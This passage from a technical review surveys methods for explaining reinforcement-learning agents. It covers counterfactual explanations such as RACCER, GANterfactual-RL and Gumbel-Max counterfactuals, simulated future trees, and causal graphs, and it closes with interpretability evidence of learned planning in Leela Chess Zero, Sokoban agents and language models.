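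Corcoll and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions, each with a different criterion for a good explanation. One requires only plausible contributors. Another requires that the outcome would have been less expected without the event, and a third requires an explanation so specific to the history that changing the details would weaken it. The rest favour breadth, simplicity or a combination. The researchers compared the six only on video recommendations, so nobody yet knows which would best pick out the decisive moves in a game. The breadth criterion did best on two measures of how well the model predicted users' engagement, but brought no clear gain on two measures of how well the model ranked the videos.

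The method as a whole helped agents learn. In Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools, Corcoll and colleagues withheld every reward until the end. Ordinary PPO hardly improved on random play. In games of up to 1,000 steps, agents trained with the explanations earned about twice as much reward as those trained with LaRe, another method that uses a language model to assign credit. In WordCraft, where the agent combines items to make new ones, all the methods solved the easy tasks, but only the agents trained with explanations did well on the harder ones. They performed nearly as well as agents whose credit came from the game's true recipes.

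That last comparison is the best evidence that the model found the right events, since the true recipes are known. But the model never replays the game without an event, even when instructed to consider what would have happened. It also uses general knowledge of how tools and recipes work, which may help less in a game with unfamiliar rules. A stricter test would give the model the record of such a game, randomise the moves it picks, and compare the resulting loss with the loss from randomising other moves.

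## What would have happened if the agent had moved differently?

Replacing a move with a random one shows how much the move mattered, but people usually want to compare it with a particular alternative. Someone watching the key-and-door game might ask why the agent didn't take the coin. They may be asking what would have had to be different for the agent to take it, in which case the answer is another position, such as a first screen without a key. Or they may be asking what would have happened next if it had, and then the answer is another continuation, in which the agent walks round the door and finishes with 3.

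What position would have led the agent to choose a different move is a separate question from what would have happened after that move. A researcher can investigate the first by showing the network altered screens, but needs the rules of the game or a simulator to answer the second.

### Redrawing the screen

For a classifier, a counterfactual explanation is usually a small change to the input that changes the output. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might learn that a slightly higher income would have led to approval. In 2021, Matthew Olson and co-authors applied this idea to agents that play Atari games. Their method takes a screen and an action the agent didn't choose, and generates a similar screen on which the agent would choose that action.

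Saulières lists Olson's method among three that use generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to create images and a second network is trained to tell them apart from real ones. In Olson's method, one network compresses the screen, and another is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from the compressed version. The first network is trained to make that prediction harder, so the compressed version keeps the scene but loses most of the information about the move. The generator can then redraw the scene to match a different move.

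The generator can make mistakes. In an example from the game Ms. Pac-Man that Saulières reproduces, Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the generated screen. A later method, *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), put her safely in the left part of the maze when given the same original screen. It groups recorded screens by the action the agent chose and trains a network to translate a screen from one group into another. It needs only the agent's actions, while Olson's method needs access to the inside of the agent's network.

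Even a flawless picture can mislead, because two positions that look alike may be many moves apart. In the key-and-door game, a small key icon may be the only visible difference between a screen where the agent opens the door and one where it walks round. But an agent that has the key can't get rid of it, so no sequence of moves leads from the first screen to the second. Conversely, a single move can change the whole screen.

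*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) lists four differences between agents and models trained on labelled examples. For an agent, each state depends on earlier moves, and the causes of a decision may lie in the past or the future. Those causes may include goals, plans and unexpected events as well as features of the state. An agent also has no natural equivalent of a training set, which many counterfactual methods search for similar examples.

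They illustrate this with a grid where an agent must take a key to the lock of the same colour, and where stepping on ice occasionally brings a large penalty. If the agent moves right, it may be because it picked up the blue key earlier, because the blue lock is that way, or because it prefers a quick route across the ice to a safe one. A redrawn screen conveys the last reason poorly. It would be more informative to say that an agent that cared more about safety would have gone another way.

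### Positions within reach

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for sequences of actions instead of altered images. Starting from the present state $s$, their method looks for a sequence $A$ that leads to a state $s'$ where the agent would choose the requested action $a'$. It scores each sequence on three measures, and lower is better for all of them:

$$R = \text{length of } A \qquad F = 1 - \prod_{i} \frac{e^{Q(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s_i,b)}} \qquad U = 1 - P\bigl(\text{agent chooses } a' \text{ in } s'\bigr)$$

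$R$ is reachability, the number of moves needed. $F$ is fidelity, which is low if the agent would probably make those moves. $U$ is the chance that random events along the way prevent the result. The method estimates this chance by repeating the sequence in a simulator. A tree search finds the sequence with the lowest combined score.

Suppose someone asks at the start of the key-and-door game in what position the agent would walk round the door. Taking the coin leads to such a position in one move, but the agent wouldn't take the coin. Its $Q$ estimates are 10 for the key and 3 for the coin, so the formula gives the coin a probability of only 0.0009, and $F$ is 0.999, almost the worst possible. Like SARFA's scores, $F$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so dividing them all by 100 would lower it to 0.52.

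Gajcin and Dusparic compared the two methods on a grid where the agent must shoot a dragon while trees grow back, and on Frozen Lake. For fully trained agents, the averages were:

| Measure | RACCER, dragon | RACCER, Frozen Lake | GANterfactual-RL, dragon | GANterfactual-RL, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced an answer (%) | 75.4 | 80.75 | 100 | 100 |
| Possible under the rules (%) | 100 | 100 | 76 | 100 |
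| Agent really chooses $a'$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Reachability, scaled to 0–1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Fidelity | 0.79 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of failure | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

The comparison favors RACCER, which searches for low scores on the last three measures and discards any state where the agent wouldn't choose $a'$, so it gets a perfect score in the third row by design. GANterfactual-RL was built for images, and its answers got the worst possible score whenever a search of limited depth couldn't find them. Still, the search found almost none of its answers, which is good evidence that similar-looking states can be out of reach.

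RACCER found no answer for 123 of the 500 dragon positions. In 80 of these, no answer existed because a well-trained agent would never choose the requested action. Its fidelity scores of 0.79 and 0.6 are also fairly high, which means the agent would usually not have followed the suggested path.

In a user study, 63 people who saw RACCER's examples later predicted the agent's moves with 76.19 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.94 per cent for 58 people who saw examples from GANterfactual-RL. The difference is statistically significant, but every group saw explanations, so the study doesn't show how much either method helped. RACCER had no advantage when people chose which of two agents suited a stated preference. They were right 53.17 per cent of the time with RACCER and 58.62 per cent with GANterfactual-RL, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

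If someone asks why the agent is opening the door, the most useful counterfactual is that it would have walked round if it had taken the coin. RACCER can't find this because it only searches forward, and the counterfactual changes a past move. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, present a software library called EARL that can. One of its four methods, RACCER-Rewind, goes back a number of steps and searches for other actions that would have led to a different decision now.

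They tested the library on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing system, in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. In 100 selected states, all four methods produced an answer 99 per cent of the time. This was easier than the dragon game because any change of action counted as an answer. The RACCER variants always gave possible states, while 18 per cent of GANterfactual-RL's answers broke a rule, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it can hold. But GANterfactual-RL, once trained for many hours, answered in under a millisecond, while the others took between 35 and 191 seconds per answer.

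### Keeping the luck the same

A researcher can find out what would have followed from another move by playing out both moves and comparing the results. In their review, Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method by van der Waa and co-authors that simulates the agent's policy and an alternative for a set number of steps, then reports the outcomes that occurred under the agent's policy but not under the alternative. In the key-and-door game, only fetching the key leads to the treasure.

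If a game involves chance, a new simulation may also have different random outcomes. Suppose walking round the door gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, instead of always 2. A player takes the coin, walks round and gets 4, for a return of 5. What would have happened if it had fetched the key and still walked round?

A fresh roll-out flips again, so it gives an expected 2 from the walk. A true counterfactual keeps everything about that particular play except the changed move, including the flip, so the walk still pays 4. The returns for each pair of moves are:

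| Moves | Fresh roll-out, on average | Same flip |
|---|---|---|
| Take the coin, walk round (as played) | 3 | 5 |
| Fetch the key, walk round | 2 | 4 |
| Take the coin, open | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch the key, open | 10 | 10 |

Within either column, fetching the key and walking round is worth 1 less than what the player did. But comparing the actual return of 5 with the average of 2 from fresh roll-outs makes the loss look like 3, because it includes 2 from the player's good luck. Fresh roll-outs are better for judging whether a move was sensible, since the player couldn't have known how the flip would land. Explaining why this particular play ended as it did requires keeping the flip the same.

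The second column also assumes that, under the game's rules, the same flip decides the payment with and without the key. The game might instead use a separate coin for players who have the key, in which case the expected payment would be 2 even in a true counterfactual. Or the same coin might pay players with the key when it lands the other way up, and the payment would be 0. In all three games, each kind of player gets 0 half the time and 4 half the time. Nobody could tell the games apart from recorded plays, however many there were, because no player passes the door both with and without the key in the same play.

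### An assumption that data can't test

In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) deal with this problem by choosing a causal model in which the next state is a fixed function of the present state, the action and random noise. To answer a counterfactual question, they infer which noise could have produced what actually happened, change the action, and apply the same function with the same noise.

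Many functions fit the same transition probabilities but give different counterfactual answers. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the Gumbel-Max model:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s'} \bigl\{ \log P(s' \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s'} \bigr\}$$

The score of each possible next state $s'$ is the logarithm of its probability plus its own random number $U_{t,s'}$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The state with the highest score comes next. This selects each state with exactly its original probability.

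The model has counterfactual stability, which means that a different outcome can replace the observed one only if the new action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it does the observed outcome's. In the example, the walk has the same odds with and without the key, so the payment stays at 4. If players with the key got 4 only a quarter of the time, half of the noise values that produced the original 4 would still produce it. The counterfactual chance of 4 would then be one half, compared with one quarter in a fresh roll-out.

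Even the way states are labeled affects the expected payment. It stays at 4 only if "finished with a payment of 4" is the same state for both kinds of player. If the final state also recorded who had the key, the model would use separate random numbers for the two versions of that state. The observed result would then provide no information about the alternative, and the expected payment would go back to 2.

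Stability is a reasonable assumption about how chance works, but the data can't test it. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the model they chose. In a computer game, a researcher can often avoid the problem by replaying the game with the same random numbers. This needs care, because a different move may use up an extra random number and shift all the later ones.

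### The best play with a few changes

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ask how a recorded play could have gone better with at most $k$ different actions. They build a new decision problem that uses the counterfactual probabilities $P_\tau$ for the recorded play $\tau$, and solve it backwards from the last step. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the best average return from state $s$ with $r$ steps and $c$ changes left:

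$$h(s,r,c) = \max_{a} \Bigl[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s', r-1, c') \Bigr]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $c'$ equals $c$ if $a$ is the recorded action and $c-1$ if it isn't. When no changes are left, only the recorded action is allowed. This approach, called dynamic programming, avoids trying every sequence separately. The computation grows in proportion to the number of actions, the length of the play, $k$ and the square of the number of states.

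The result is a rule for choosing actions rather than a fixed list of them, because the noise is only partly known and the best second change may depend on what happens after the first.

With at most one change allowed ($k=1$), the player who got 5 does best by changing nothing. Fetching the key but still walking round gives 4, and trying the door without the key gives 1. The best alternative is to fetch the key and open the door, which gives 10 but takes two changes ($k=2$).

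The method changes some of the recorded actions and repeats the rest. In the original key-and-door game, the agent would open the door once it had the key, so changing only its first move would be enough. These explanations therefore show how play could have gone better, not what the agent would have done after a different first move. Hong and Wang object that counting changed actions means little in many applications, because after an early change even the same later actions lead through different states.

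Their own method trains a new agent to produce a better path. It rewards the new agent for reaching the goal, for staying close to the original path, and for choosing actions the original agent would probably have chosen. They measure closeness by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one path into the other.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested their method on artificial problems and on records of 73 patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each patient attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme of the session, out of 11 themes.

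Changing up to three sessions brought only a modest average improvement for most patients, but more than 3 per cent for a fifth. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were nearly optimal in hindsight. For one patient, the average improvement was 9.5 per cent. The suggested changes mostly replaced work on the patient's thoughts with activities, around the time the depression began to get worse. A psychologist from the original trial found this sensible because working on thoughts is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

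Her opinion supports the general advice, but not the claim about what would have happened to this patient. The method's reported average can't be worse than the original, because the method can always repeat the original sessions. The five levels of severity may also leave out things that influenced both the therapist's choice and the patient's recovery, which would bias the estimated probabilities. A trial that assigned themes at random could remove that bias, but it couldn't test the Gumbel-Max assumption, because each patient's week can be observed only once.

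### Changing an action by a little

Counting changed actions doesn't work well for an insulin dose or the thrust of an engine, because an agent can change every dose slightly. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much each action changes in proportion to its original size:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

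where $a_i$ is the original action, $a'_i$ is the new one, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 1 to 2 counts for about 1, while raising it from 10 to 11 counts for about 0.1. Any change to a dose of zero is divided by $\delta$ alone, so even a tiny one may count for a lot.

The aim is to find the smallest change in actions that leads to a higher return. In practice, Dong and colleagues train a new policy to maximise the return minus $\lambda D$, where $D$ measures how much the actions change and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. They subtract the penalty at the end of each play. One policy can then produce alternatives for many recorded plays, such as a patient's whole history.

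In one example, an hour of blood-sugar control has a return of 12.8, and an alternative series of doses, at a distance of 1.13 from the original, has a return of 13.7. The alternative can also follow fixed medical rules, such as giving 0.03 units whenever blood sugar is below a certain level.

Dong and colleagues present their method's lack of a causal model as an advantage. Without one, however, its alternatives are new roll-outs, and one of them may have a higher return only because of better luck. Suppose the player in the coin-flip game had walked round and got 0. Repeating the same moves would return 4 half the time, which would count as an improvement at a distance of zero. One of their measures of success is the share of recorded plays for which at least one of several attempts has a higher return. In a game with much chance, making more attempts could by itself raise that share.

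### A tree of likely futures

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) uses new roll-outs to show what may follow from a decision the agent hasn't yet carried out. Its method, SPOT, samples $N$ actions from the agent's policy in the current state and counts how often each occurs. A simulator then produces the next state for each distinct action, and the process repeats from each new state to a chosen depth. In the resulting tree, branches with higher counts represent more likely moves.

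SPOT compares two paths through the tree. One follows the most frequent action at every step. The other starts with the second most frequent action, then follows the most frequent ones. SPOT tracks rewards, value estimates, queue lengths and other quantities along each path, and uses the comparison to advise a human operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

The test case is a simulated crossroads where the agent chooses among four traffic-light settings every five seconds. Gozlan and Goldman blocked a lane for ten minutes beyond the range of the sensors, so the agent couldn't observe the queue that built up. Shortly after the blockage began, the agent strongly favoured one setting, but SPOT recommended that the operator intervene and choose another, which led to better results in the tree. SHAP values for the same decision showed only which sensor readings had influenced it, and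 those readings looked normal.

This clearly shows what an explanation of the present input leaves out. But the useful information came from the simulator, which presumably contained the blocked lane because the whole experiment ran inside it. At a real crossroads, someone would first have to add the blockage to the simulator. With a depth of three, the tree also covers only about 15 seconds. Gozlan and Goldman illustrate the method with two decisions and haven't yet run a user study.

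Sampling from a confident agent's policy may also produce no alternative to compare. The agent in the key-and-door game always fetches the key, so the tree would have only one branch at the start. For agents without explicit probabilities, SPOT computes them from the $Q$ estimates, which gives the coin a probability of 0.0009. With 100 samples, as in the traffic test, there is a 91 per cent chance that the coin never appears. Someone who asks about the coin would do better to force that move in the simulator. The tree also does not show whether the agent considers any of these futures.

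Gozlan and Goldman prove that the most frequent action in the tree will almost certainly be the policy's most probable one if the sample is large enough. The theorem doesn't show that the simulated futures are accurate. Their algorithm also simulates each distinct action only once at each point in the tree, so a branch may look good or bad because of a single lucky or unlucky event.

### Arrows between armies

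Single moves can be too small to explain a strategy game in which each player controls many units at once. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) instead draw a graph of how larger quantities, such as the number of barracks or long-range units on each side, affect one another. Experts choose these quantities. They test the method in MicroRTS, a simple war game where players gather resources, construct buildings and produce fighting units.

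The method needs records of play but no simulator. For each pair of quantities, a statistical model predicts how the second will change, given the first and all the others. The method then compares the predictions for a high and a low value of the first quantity, and draws an arrow if the difference is consistently above or below zero. The same models can produce a graph for one moment in a game, with a number on each arrow. One such graph linked more barracks to more long-range units, and more long-range units to fewer enemy heavy units.

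An arrow supports a what-if claim only under ignorability, the assumption that nothing else influences both ends of the arrow once the model accounts for the listed quantities. Zhang and colleagues added elapsed time to the model because some quantities rise together simply as the game goes on. They argue that the list includes everything relevant, but in MicroRTS it consists of counts of units. An army near the enemy's base may both gain reinforcements and destroy more enemies. A graph of unit counts could then show the destroyed enemies as an effect of the reinforcements, and the records alone can't rule out this mistake.

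To check whether the graphs match the agents, Zhang and colleagues used them to predict the agents' actions in four games. In a small version of MicroRTS, the graphs were right 86.0 per cent of the time and decision trees 80.3 per cent. In CartPole the trees did better, with 94.1 per cent against 91.4. The graphs therefore contain useful information about the agents' choices, but a quantity can help predict an action without causing it. Zhang and colleagues also simulated producing more heavy units in one position, and one of these units later destroyed an enemy heavy unit, which was consistent with the graph. This tests an arrow in the graph more directly, but it is only one case.

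Eight experienced players of strategy games then predicted what would happen a few steps after a given position. All eight answers were correct when the players had the graph for that moment, compared with four out of eight when they had SHAP values and access to earlier positions instead. Each player answered different questions under the two conditions. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and too small for a statistical comparison. A loop in which long-range and heavy units each reduced the other confused one player, who understood it only after an explanation that the agent was choosing which of the two to produce.

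## Does the agent plan ahead, and can its plan be read from its network?

A simulated continuation shows what will follow from a move, but not whether the agent chose the move for that reason. One agent might fetch a key to open a door with a reward behind it, while another goes for anything shaped like a key. Their simulated continuations may be the same, but the reward explains only the first agent's choice.

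The difference matters when the game changes. If the first screen showed the door bricked up, the first agent would take the coin and the second would still fetch the key. Researchers can test agents on altered games like this or look for the plan inside the agent.

### Agents that search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine built on the same design as AlphaZero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how it chooses a move. Its network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. The search visits a move more often if the policy head gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions with good predicted results, and Leela plays the move with the most visits.

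The main line of the tree starts with that move and follows the most-visited reply at each later position. In the key-and-door game, the main line would be fetching the key and opening the door. A person could compare it with the line after taking the coin, which ends with a total of 3. A search engine uses its tree to choose a move, whereas SPOT's tree of futures comes from a separate program and is never used by the agent.

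The main line is still only part of the reason for a move, because the move's score combines results from all the positions that the search visited after it. The tree also doesn't explain the network's outputs. It may show that a line ends in a position with a predicted 80 per cent chance of winning, but not why the value head made that prediction, or why the policy head gave some other move such a low probability that the search hardly examined it. MuZero, a related program, searches with a learned model of the game instead of the real rules, so its main line shows only what the model predicts.

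The policy head is trained to match the visit counts from search, so the network learns some of the results of search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela's policy network is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any search. Each move then comes from a single pass through the network, with no search tree to inspect. The network may have learned to look ahead internally, or to recognize what good moves tend to look like.

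### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that learns to predict something about the game from the numbers inside a network, which are called activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights learned from examples. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. If a probe can accurately predict a move that the agent makes later, the present activations contain information about that move.

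A probe may be able to predict an agent's plan from its network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. For example, if an agent in a key-and-door game always has the key when it reaches the door, a probe could learn to predict "has the key" from activations that record only the agent's position. The probe may also work out the answer itself. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights, and see how much worse it does.

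In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations and measure the effect on its output. In activation patching, they run the network on two slightly different positions, copy an activation from one run into the other, and let the altered run continue. Ablation sets an activation to zero, and steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Chess researchers usually measure the change in the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. A fall of 1.88, for example, lowers a probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

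Interventions can also mislead. Earlier work had shown that the choice of altered input and replacement value can change the conclusion, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, used six types of intervention. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that changing one output without replaying what follows may miss the effect on the rest of the game.

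### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that Leela's policy network could probably solve only by looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept the puzzles that the full network solved but a smaller version of Leela could not, about 22,500 in all. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

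In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela's network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the activations for h4 mattered before the rook moved there.

For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that greatly affected the full network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the full network's run on the original position, one square at a time. In layer 10 of the 15-layer network, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the changed square, lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

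They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Components called attention heads pass information between squares, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares. In one head, they zeroed the one weight that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in that head had much less effect.

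Another experiment hid the consequences of the third move from the network. Some heads pass information along the paths that a particular piece can travel. If the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the "rook heads" from passing information out of the rook's future square, which should have kept the network from computing what the rook would attack from there. In 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer continuations, blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

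A probe that compared the activations of pairs of squares predicted the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

These results come from difficult puzzles that the network had solved. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of them, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of puzzles before this selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line, so they claim to have found look-ahead but not search, which would compare several lines.

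### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most groups of five-move puzzles. The effect was strong if the third and fourth moves landed on the same square and the fifth on a new one, and weak if the fifth landed on the same square as the fourth.

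The evidence that the network looks seven moves ahead is much weaker than the evidence for three. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and the probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network. Probes could also predict the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no strong direct effect.

The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found was less general than it first seemed. It was the most important head in three-move puzzles where the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and patching it in those puzzles lowered the log odds by 0.73. In puzzles where the three moves landed on three different squares, no single head mattered much. The head they found also had a larger role when checkmate was near, while another head was more active in other positions.

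Cruz then looked for signs that the network compares different lines. Out of more than 4 million puzzles, about 600 had two first moves to which the network gave similar probabilities, each with a predictable continuation. To qualify, each first move needed a probability of at least 30 per cent, and each later move in its line needed at least 70 per cent.

If the network compares the two lines of play, disturbing the later part of one should make the network more likely to choose the other. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The effects were smaller than in the single-line puzzles, and each group of puzzles contained only 36 to 111 positions. This is reasonable evidence that two lines can affect one choice, but it doesn't show that the network compares many lines, as a tree search does.

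### A solution the network finds but doesn't play

Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's policy head to the activations after each layer, to see which move the network would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them.

The tests of Jenner and colleagues still showed look-ahead in these positions. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

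The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, but the network usually chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favoured safe play too strongly. They steered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering in random directions was much less effective.

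This supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides the solution, although the measures of safety came from another chess program, Stockfish, and may not match anything Leela's network represents. In a forgotten puzzle, a probe may correctly read a winning line from the network, but that line can't explain the move, because the network played a different one.

Search usually corrects the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used to produce Leela's training data, an average of 93.1 per cent of the visits went to the correct move. The main line of that search would help explain the full engine's move, but not the network's own move without search.

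### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent agent that had learned the game without an explicit model of it. Before each move, the agent's network makes three passes, called ticks, through its three layers. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for each square of the 8-by-8 board.

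Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Probes that received only the network's 32 numbers for a square did far better than probes that received the raw input. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

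The paths changed from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some examples, a longer path replaced a direct one that turned out to be impossible. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as one would expect if the agent was still improving its plan.

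To test whether the plan controls play, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

In half the levels the choice of route was for the agent itself, and in the other half it was for a box. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The success rates, in per cent, were:

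| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These figures are for whole levels, so they include the effects on later moves. But Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the agent wasn't just following a plan they had inserted once. Their illustrated examples are better evidence of planning, because new arrows appeared along the long route on squares they hadn't edited.

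### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning process in a Sokoban agent of the same design. They could read the plan without probes. The agent's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them represent paths. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent expects to push a box right from there.

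Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing what a random 37 of them had stored still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

The network begins a plan by raising the numbers near boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend the path square by square, with one set working forward from the boxes and another backward from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.

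Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels. The same kernels carry these numbers back along the path, weakening it until another branch becomes stronger. If the channels represent two directions for the same square, each direction suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested these steps by interfering with them. In one level, a path hit a wall and the network switched to another branch. When they forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked path and its plan went through the wall. In another level with two equally good routes, they removed the weights through which the directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

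They also strengthened the extension kernels by multiplying their weights by 1.4. This let the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solve a 40-by-40 level. The last part of the original network can't process a larger board, so a small probe chose the actions instead. The result shows that the path-building process can work on a much larger board, but not that the complete agent can.

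Editing the path channels directly also gave more control over the agent's next action than using probes. Edits to the box channels produced the desired action in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

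In their account, the agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. It doesn't seem to compare the routes' lengths, because the numbers in the path channels don't reflect length, even though each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

### Planning or familiar patterns?

A sceptic could say that these networks recognise familiar kinds of position and produce a move that usually works there, and that information about a later move might simply be part of the pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the chess experiments can't settle this.

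For example, a network could learn to recognise a knight sacrifice that allows checkmate by a rook on h4. The network would need information about h4, so patching that square would make it fail even if it never worked through the moves in order. The large differences between types of puzzle fit this explanation. But the attention head that Jenner and colleagues found responds to similar patterns whether they occur early or late in a line, which suggests a more general mechanism.

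The evidence from Sokoban is stronger because the researchers changed parts of the process and got the specific errors or improvements that their account predicted. If the agent had only memorised familiar positions, removing one negative signal should not make it draw a path through a wall, and strengthening its kernels should not help it find routes on a board 16 times larger. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent adjusting its plan when walls appear or disappear during play.

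Each kernel is a learned pattern for extending a path by one square, but the network can build routes through unfamiliar levels by applying these patterns repeatedly and weakening paths that fail. This fits Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, which requires an agent to form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and let them influence what it does. Someone who thinks planning requires an explicit comparison of expected returns may still disagree that this is planning.

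Researchers could run a similar test in the key-and-door game by finding activations on the first screen that predict the agent will open the door, and changing them to predict it will walk round the door instead. Going for the coin would then be the better first move. If the agent did so, its plan to open the door would be part of the reason it normally fetches the key.

### Beyond chess and Sokoban

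Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent that plays Mini PacMan and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more training runs, but those runs all used the same design and game. Leela and the Sokoban agents keep separate activations for each square, so researchers know roughly where to look for a future move. Plans may be much harder to find in a network without this layout.

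*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello without being shown the board. When researchers edited the model's internal representation of the board, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This shows that the model uses a representation of the current position, but not that it plans.

There is some evidence that language models plan what they write. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, represented a rhyming word before it wrote the line that ended with it, and suppressing that representation changed the line. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test to a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. They looked for internal features that pointed to a later word, then suppressed those features before the model reached that word.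 They counted a case as planning only if the suppression removed the later word and changed both the next word and at least one other word in between.

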